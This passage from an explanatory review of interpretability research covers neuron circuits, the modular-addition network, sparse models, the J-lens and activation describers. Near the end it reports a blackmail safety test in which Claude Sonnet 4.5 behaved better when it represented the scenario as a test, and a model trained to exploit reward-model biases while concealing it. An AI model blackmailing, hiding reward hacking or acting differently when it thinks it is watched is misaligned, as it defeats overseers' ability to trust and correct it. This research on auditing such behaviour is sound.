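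In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used neurons for safety work. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also done less well than such classifiers. Adding a neuron's output vector changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and it needed no training.

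### Combinations of neurons

Even a complete list of correct descriptions might miss something that only shows when neurons act together. The Hindustan Times reports this worry of Nanda's with a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model has about 1.3 million neurons and therefore nearly 900 billion pairs, far too many to check one by one.

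Some evidence suggests that pairs of autoencoder units can have meanings of their own. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined the tokens on which both units in a pair were active. Sometimes a language model could find nothing in common between the two units, yet the tokens they shared formed a clear concept. In 6 of the 120 pairs, the shared tokens had no describable pattern, even where the units were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

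But a particular behaviour may depend on few enough neurons to study them together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". The researchers, most of them at the non-profit laboratory Transluce, judged a set of neurons by the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one:

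faithfulness = (preference with only the set − preference with no neurons) / (preference of the whole model − preference with no neurons)

"No neurons" here means that every neuron is set to its average activation, which removes what is specific to the sentence. Suppose "are" scores higher than the alternative by 4.0 points in the whole model, 0.2 with no neurons, and 3.9 with only the chosen set. Subtracting 0.2 from both 3.9 and 4.0 gives a faithfulness of 3.7/3.8, or 0.97. Ablating a good set while leaving everything else running should also eliminate the gap between the scores.

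About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both measures, matching the features of a sparse autoencoder, which many researchers had expected to do much better. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the output of the MLP layer, where a second set of weights has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the sets of neurons needed about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap with the autoencoder features. Using neurons also avoids a problem with learned dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders, which never rebuild the activations exactly and leave an error that nobody can interpret.

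The 200 neurons are enough to choose between two forms of a verb in simple sentences, while the 286,000 that Gemma needs per token preserve nearly everything about the prediction. Someone with a specific question may therefore have much less to read than someone who wants a complete account.

In another task, Arora and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the step from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. This supports prediction and partly explains how the model reaches its answer.

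In both cases, the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups of neurons without specifying their job in advance. A group counts as necessary if ablating it substantially changes the model's predictions, and as sufficient if the predictions stay about the same when it is kept and the other neurons in the same layers are ablated. In one case, six neurons, together with four that are always active, could replace all the neurons in six layers. The predictions differed from the original ones by a median of 0.053 nats, where 0 means no difference. The search left many other prompts unexplained. It may have missed the relevant groups, or the model may use too many neurons on those prompts for any small group to explain its behaviour.

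## Recovering an algorithm from the weights

Researchers can know which 200 neurons make a verb agree with its subject without knowing what those neurons calculate. They have worked out the calculation for a few small networks. The best-known example is a one-layer transformer that adds numbers, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

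The network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and must output their sum modulo 113, the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became nearly perfect on pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

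### Waves in the embedding table

The embedding table gives each of the 113 numbers a vector with 128 coordinates. The values of any one coordinate across all the numbers form a list of 113 values. Any such list is a sum of waves that complete a whole number of cycles over its length, and a Fourier transform measures each wave's strength. In a table of random numbers, all 56 possible frequencies would be about equally strong. In the trained network, only six stood out, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles.

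A cosine and a sine of the same frequency place the numbers on a circle, as they did with the months. At frequency k, the number a lies at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past 113 means going round the circle again. The network has only the cosines and sines of the angles, so it combines them with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

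sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers calculate these approximately. The output weights then give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as weights. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the cosine of zero is 1.

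A clock face shows the same calculation for sums modulo 12. To add 10 and 5, we put 10 at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 5 at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives 0.5·(−0.87) − (−0.87)·0.5 = 0, and the second gives (−0.87)·(−0.87) + 0.5·0.5 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

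With 113 numbers and a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answers 0.998. Adding up waves of several frequencies widens the gap. If the network's five waves all had the same height, the right answer would score 5, and the best wrong answers, which are 16 too high or too low, would score about 2.6.

### Testing the explanation

The weights from the 512 MLP neurons to the 113 possible answers have the structure this account requires. They consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, plus a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent. Most neurons also depend mainly on a single frequency. For 433 of them, a formula containing only products of sines and cosines at one frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in their activation.

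Nanda and colleagues then altered the network to see whether the rest of it mattered:

| Version of the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.00000024 |
| Scores replaced by a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| MLP activations reduced to the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| The ten directions removed from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than random guessing, which gives a loss of 4.73. With only those ten directions, it does slightly better than the original network, which suggests that the removed parts were noise. The account therefore explains the whole computation, from the input table to the output.

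It also explains grokking. The researchers measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. The waves had begun to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, long before accuracy on new pairs improved, so the network learned to add more gradually than its test accuracy suggested. Accuracy on new pairs improved between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, a rule that shrinks weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

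### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this procedure the Clock and reported a second one. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In one of them, they fixed the attention so that it could only add the vectors of the two numbers. This left the network with no easy way to multiply cosines, a step the Clock requires.

This network could instead use the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 5 is (−0.18, −0.18), which lies in the direction of 225 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 450 degrees, or 90 after a full turn, and so 3 o'clock again. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies on the opposite side, at 45 degrees, and doubling also gives 90. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. Finding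 the slice requires absolute values, which ReLU units can compute, as they do in the network for |x₁ − x₂|. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is zero for numbers on opposite sides, such as 9 and 3 or 10 and 4, so their midpoints cannot be used to work out the sum. Networks get around this by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The fixed-attention network was right 33 per cent of the time with one circle and 91 per cent with three. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent.

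In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that there are two procedures. They downloaded the published Clock and Pizza networks and examined all neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the inputs to these neurons, and the inputs formed the same filled disc when plotted on those components. The neurons in both were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which was thought to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

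*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares what both networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each group of neurons favours answers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and the right answer is the only one that every group favours. Researchers therefore agree about the circles and frequencies, but not about how best to describe what the network does with them, even though it has only one layer and they can test it on every possible input.

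### Reading an attention head

In the addition network, attention brings the two numbers together at the position of the equals sign. Each attention head has four tables of weights, called query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). If xᵢ is the vector at the current position and xⱼ the vector at an earlier one, the head's calculations are

score of position j = (Q xᵢ)·(K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

what the head copies from j = (OV) xⱼ

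The ᵀ in QᵀK means that the rows and columns of Q are swapped. A standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The head multiplies what it copies from each position by that position's share and adds up the results. The product QᵀK therefore determines how much the head copies from each position, and the product OV determines what it copies.

Suppose a head helps close strings in program code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened them. Its first product could give a score of 5 to any opening quotation mark and 0 to every other token. If one of ten tokens is an opening mark, it gets about 94 per cent of the attention. The second product could turn a double mark into +1 and a single mark into −1. The head then writes about 0.94 into the residual stream for a double mark or −0.94 for a single one, and the sign shows which mark should close the string.

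The four tables are harder to interpret separately, because rotating the query and key tables in the same way changes every number in them but leaves QᵀK and the scores the same. For a head in the first layer, we can also multiply both products by the embedding table to list which tokens attend to which and what the head copies from each. This works less directly in later layers, because the stream there also contains the output of all earlier layers.

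A task may also involve many heads. A well-known circuit from 2022 picks the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that this circuit has more than two dozen heads and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The essay's author also worked on OpenAI's attempt to train networks with simpler circuits.

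### Training with mostly zero weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

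They then chose 20 simple tasks in which a model has to pick one of two continuations. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. On average, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. The first neuron determines which position a later attention head attends to, and the second determines what the head copies from there, as in the example above. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so nearly a quarter of their connections serve this task.

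Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Before testing long lists, Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that the model would make mistakes on them. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused mistakes.

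One of the two circuits would have been easier to find than the other without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and less important parts that the researchers left out have another 1,217. The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other things.

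Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights are readable without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 per cent.

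| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 1.5 |
| Ordinary, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4 |

Sparse training helps, but at least 85 per cent of the remaining weights still failed. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some of the weights that failed may have a simple meaning that the rules couldn't express. Even a rule that passes predicts only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

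The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. At a fixed model size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Wider models improve both, but nobody has yet kept circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In work they describe as preliminary, the researchers also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one through learned translations between their layers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

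### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition starts from a finished model and tries to divide its weights into simple components. The simplest possible component of a weight table reads one direction v and writes one direction u:

output of the component = u · (v·x)

Adding up enough of these components can reproduce any table, usually in many ways. For example, the table that leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged could be the sum of one component that copies the first coordinate and another that copies the second. Two components that copy the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) would add up to the same table. We can't tell from the weights alone which pair to prefer, so the method also has to use the network's behavior on data.

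*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for components that add up to the model's original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Removing the unneeded components, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the output much. For example, if one component adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so both count as needed. There are far too many combinations to try, so a program searches for the ones that change the output most, and training adjusts the components to reduce that change.

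Two earlier versions of the method, both from 2025, had worked on toy models, and other researchers had applied the second to one layer of GPT-2. The 2026 version split all of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, except the tables for input and output tokens. It produced about 10,000 active components, and an average of 205 were needed for each token. Many had recognisable roles, and some in the attention layers spanned several heads. One pair detected the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also changed the model's predictions about emotions by hand-editing components.

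The components don't reproduce the model very precisely. The model's loss was 2.71 originally and 2.72 with all the components, but between 2.94 and 3.02 with only those the method selected as necessary. The original model had reached a loss in that range after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The components withstood a short search for damaging combinations fairly well, but a search of 160 steps found combinations that made the predictions entirely different. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to survive every such search, though they don't claim to know which ones it should survive.

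The largest model that researchers have split this way so far appears to be Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai split only one of its weight tables in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), but they split all 72 tables of GPT-2 small, a much smaller model from 2019, into 442,368 components. There they found several known steps of the circuit that chooses between Mary and John. Removing two components from one head's query and key tables largely stopped the head from attending to the repeated name.

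Cao and colleagues tie each component to a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained at the same time, in order to choose among the many possible decompositions. A language model was then given five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 57 per cent of the time with components from Qwen-3-8B, compared with 22 per cent for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues and 20 per cent for guessing. But sparse autoencoders find different features each time they are trained, so the components may also depend on the training run. The new method also drops the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination.

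### Different weights, same function

Networks with different weights can have the same explanation. We can put the 512 neurons of the addition network in any order, as long as their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. There are more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, and all of them give the same outputs. Rescaling a neuron's weights, as in the small network, doesn't change the outputs either. The explanation in terms of five frequencies doesn't depend on the order of the neurons or the scale of their activations.

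Other differences do matter. The small network computes |x₁ − x₂| with two hidden units, one for each sign of the difference. A network with a direct path from input to output needs only one unit:

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)

For (3, 1) this gives 4 − 2 = 2, and for (1, 4) it gives 0 + 3 = 3, the same as before. Someone who saw only the outputs couldn't tell the two calculations apart. They would have to look inside, for example by ablating the hidden unit. The new network would then output −2 for (3, 1), a value the original network can't produce.

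Examining a network's internals may still not show which algorithm it uses. Suppose a network contains two copies of the addition circuit and averages their scores. Each copy is sufficient without the other, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return either one, but neither would fully explain the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that in very small networks that compute logical functions, many different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations that fit equally well.

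Training also affects how orderly a network is inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw nearly the same picture. Some had evolved over many generations as people selected images they liked, while others had learned the finished picture through ordinary training. The evolved networks represented parts of the picture in an orderly way, but ordinary training left the same information in scattered, overlapping pieces, which the researchers call a fractured and entangled representation. Being able to read one network therefore doesn't guarantee that another with the same behaviour will be readable. This is also a reason for caution when researchers study sparse models in place of ordinary ones.

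### Checking an explanation

Researchers usually test whether a circuit is both sufficient and necessary, as they did with groups of neurons, and Gao and colleagues ran both tests. The results depend on what replaces the ablated activations. If every test example contains a quoted string, an average over those examples still indicates that a quotation mark is present. Gao and colleagues used averages over all kinds of code, which removes this hint, but they accept that the test is imperfect. Drori (2026), who trained the sparse story model in the test of single weights, warns that circuits in such models may be interpretable but unfaithful.

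A stricter method, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. On the clock face, 10 + 5 and 7 + 8 both give 3. If the network keeps only the sum after the addition step, swapping its activations at that point should change nothing. But in the Pizza procedure, the midpoint is 0.26 from the centre for the first pair and 0.97 for the second. The swap would change the scores but not the answer, so it could show that a Clock explanation is wrong for a network that uses the Pizza procedure. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, all existing techniques score exactly zero on the strictest measures of this kind that researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

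All these tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. The addition network has 12,769 possible inputs, which a computer can check in moments, but a text of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possibilities. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to prove a minimum accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. A proof that consists of running the network on every input requires no understanding of the mechanism, but it is very long. They found that shorter proofs required more understanding, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a better guarantee.

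The addition network shows how explaining a network can shorten a proof that it is correct. If its scores exactly followed the formula with five equal waves, they would depend only on a + b − c, so comparing the right answer with the 112 wrong ones would cover every pair of inputs. Under the formula, the right answer's score is at least 2.4 higher than any wrong answer's, so the network would still be correct on every pair if each of its scores differed from the formula by less than 1.2.

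It is hard to prove that the differences are that small. The fitted formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the real scores, but that is an average, so a few scores could still be far off. A proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained errors in the embedding table, the attention and the neurons may cancel out in practice, but the proof has to treat them as adding up unless someone can explain why they cancel. Gross and colleagues identified this build-up of unstructured errors as a main obstacle to short proofs.

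## Translating internal states into words

Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each circuit they studied closely, even in a model trained to have simple circuits. A probe is quicker, but it only returns a score for a property that someone chose beforehand. Other methods take an activation vector from a language model and return words, as a ranked list or as paragraphs, so the reader doesn't have to know what to look for.

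### The logit lens

In 2020, a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens. It applies a transformer's output table to the residual stream's vector at an earlier layer instead of the last one, then lists the tokens with the highest scores, or logits.

The logit lens works fairly well in the last few layers, because little remains to be added to the stream. It works badly in early layers, because the output table fits the directions that final vectors use, and the layers in between may move information from one direction to another. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the output table contains (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "web". Suppose the later layers add twice the second coordinate to the first, then clear the second. A middle vector of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), and the model outputs "spider". But the logit lens gives the middle vector a score of 0 for "spider" and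 1 for "web".

The tuned lens corrects for such changes with a linear map for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. Each map can use anything that correlates with that prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer early and miss the unspoken steps that lead to it.

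### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's Claude models, calculate the correction instead of training it. They measure how a tiny change in the stream at one position would change the final vectors at that position and all later ones. The J-lens (short for Jacobian lens) uses the average of these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(this layer's vector at position t), for t′ ≥ t

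scores = U · norm(J h)

Here h is the vector to be read, U is the output table and norm is the usual rescaling before the last step. In the two-dimensional example, J has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), so J h is (2, 0) and "spider" comes first. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves every vector unchanged. In a real model, the same change to a vector can affect the output differently in different texts, and averaging over texts keeps a direction's usual effect.

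Each token has its own direction in every layer, its J-lens vector, which on average makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens lists "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activations, without changing anything else, made the model answer "6".

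On 50 two-step questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to use the intermediate step before it has calculated the answer. This counts against the possible objection that the swaps work because the "spider" vector already contains some of the "8" vector.

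In another test, the researchers swapped France for China in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to those for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Swaps failed most often when the original word was only weakly present in the J-lens reading.

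### Inside and outside the J-space

There are more tokens than dimensions, so some mixture of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. To get a meaningful decomposition, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of all points these mixtures can reach. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at above-chance levels. Together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, so most of the variance lies outside the J-space.

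The small part of a concept's vector that lies in J-space has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. The researchers built concept vectors by averaging activations from suitable prompts, without using the J-lens, and split each vector into a J-space component and a remainder. They then swapped concepts using each part separately in two tasks. In the first, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. In the second, it had to answer two-step questions.

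| Part used for the swap | New item among the top five outputs (%) | Answer changes as predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88 | 60 |
| J-space component | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The J-space component made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of the concept vectors in the first task and 10 to 15 per cent in the second. The first column is partly a result of the method, since J-lens vectors are by definition directions that affect the model's words. The second column is stronger evidence, because the swapped concept is not the word the model outputs.

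Other tasks bypass the J-space. After the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model therefore writes using other information about the language, which the swap doesn't affect.

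The J-lens can also reveal concepts that are missing from a model's output. In a safety test that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive, the readings included words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for these and related words reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from 71 to 3 per cent and raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model had therefore behaved well partly because it represented the situation as artificial, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs after the change.

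Most of this evidence comes from models whose weights are not public. However, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens on an open Llama model, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, sets out to reproduce a small example on another open model.

### Models that read other models

A list of words can't express a sentence. Another approach passes the activation to a second language model, the describer, which is often a copy of the model under study. In the simplest version, the researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's vector with the activation, and has the describer continue the text. Such methods, including Patchscopes and SelfIE, need no training, but the describer has never received a middle-layer vector in that position. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a test with activations from scientific documents. When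 the prompt asked for the document's topic, the describer replied that the document was empty. A prompt that started an abstract worked better, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the describer. According to Barez and colleagues, a commercial language model writes a control prompt that gives the model under study a property, such as a persona or a goal. It also writes a question about that property and the right answer. The describer receives the activations and the question, and training adjusts its weights until it produces the answer. In one example, reproduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the describer has to say how the assistant engages the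 user. *Doc2LoRA* reports that LatentQA could not be reproduced from its released code and weights, although other groups have trained working describers on its data.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained describers on more varied tasks, adding yes-or-no classification and predicting the text before or after an activation to LatentQA's questions. Each addition consistently improved results on tasks unlike those in training. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a model to play Taboo, in which it has to help the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without using the word. The describer identified both the aim of the game and the secret word. The experimenters know the word, so they can check the describer's answer, but the describer could have recovered only the hints from the activations and guessed "tree" from them, as a human player would.

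*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names this difficulty, text inversion, as a reason such describers are hard to evaluate. It proposes training on better conversations, some written by the model under study, and using activations from several layers and positions at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained describers of this type, with a simpler method, and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10 per cent in either direction. Their describers sometimes invented answers. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation of memorable brand names.

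### Answers that don't need the activation

A correct description may come from the text that the model under study has just read, or from the describer's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both possibilities. They first took a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses, and compared describers with an ordinary copy of the same model that saw the text and no activations. The table gives average accuracy over six categories:

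| Method | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Ministral 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Describer trained on LatentQA | 64 | 61 |
| Patchscopes | 38 | 27 |
| Text only | 64 | 68 |

A describer could therefore get these scores by recovering the word "Japan" from the activations and answering "yen" from its own knowledge. To test this, the researchers trained another model to reconstruct the input text from activations. Answers based only on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the trained describer's on most of the tasks.

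Next, they taught the model under study facts about the countries and favourite things of made-up people, which the describer had never seen. When the facts matched common associations with the people's names, a trained describer named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3 per cent, and the describer's answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones. When both the names and the attributes were invented, the describer got nothing right, although the model under study had learned those facts.

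They then taught the describer a larger set of invented facts as well. Averaged over the six attributes, the describer was right 24 per cent of the time when the model under study had learned the facts. It was right 27 per cent of the time when that model had not learned them, though a faithful describer should then have failed. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these successes could be lucky guesses.

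Li and colleagues show that a high score on a familiar test is weak evidence that a describer uses the activations it receives. Their results don't show that all describers fail. The models were small, and a linear probe trained on the same kind of activations averaged only 25 per cent, so the invented facts may have been hard to extract by any method. For a better test, they suggest inputs that the describer and the model under study would answer differently. If the describer switched to the other model's answer when it received the activations, that would show it had used them.

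### Turning the description back into an activation

One reply to this doubt is to require that the description contain enough information to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with a natural language autoencoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features. One language model describes the activation h, and a second sees only the description and outputs a vector ĥ. Training reduces

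average of |h − ĥ|²

Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the second keeps only its lower layers. The researchers first train them on Claude-generated summaries of what a model might represent after reading a text. Then the describer generates descriptions, and the researchers reward those that lead to better reconstructions. The final descriptions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

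Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text, rather than in a private code developed by the two models.

The second model also lets people edit activations in plain language. At the end of a line of verse about grabbing a carrot, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions into vectors, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activation. In about half the attempts, Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". A second experiment is more convincing because the edit didn't mention the expected output. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions showed a reward for even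 ones, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common.

Descriptions can also lead researchers to evidence they can check separately. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected a mistake in the training data, and they found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in its original language.

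They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden goal. Documents about a made-up Oxford study had taught it that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have certain biases. Further training taught it to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the root cause of this behavior. The agent could succeed without seeing the training data when it had the descriptions and could talk to the model, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The describer had started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on its own memory of the Oxford documents. That would still be useful for an audit, because the model under investigation has the same memory, but it wouldn't show that the activation contained the information when the model wrote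 the recipe.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tests whether accurate reconstruction makes descriptions true. The researchers trained autoencoders for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, but had Claude write deliberately false summaries for one of them. Another model then judged the claims in the finished descriptions against the text:

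| Summaries used at the start | Variance explained (%) | Claims that fit the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 70 | 7.6 |
| False statements | 68 | 0.7 |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although the claims in the second one's descriptions were nearly all false. Even with honest summaries, training on reconstruction reduced the share of claims that matched the text from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

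One explanation is that the second model relies mostly on a few correct words. The false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that last word, explained 67 per cent of the variance. False claims may also correspond to the text in consistent ways. If the describer always wrote "bakery" for texts about dogs, the second model could learn to turn "bakery" into a vector for dogs, but the word would mislead a human reader.

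Training removed some useless content. When every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the describer dropped that sentence within the first 12 per cent of this training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping to tell activations apart.

This experiment used a small model and little training data. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 version, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 per cent for names and 24 per cent for details. Yet it explained only 61 per cent of the variance, less than either of the small autoencoders, so reconstruction scores don't reliably show which descriptions to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and for claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, since those are more often true. Claims about the model's goals or suspicions are harder to check than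 claims about the text it has read, and the best evidence for them comes from edits that change behaviour as predicted.

### States without a ready word

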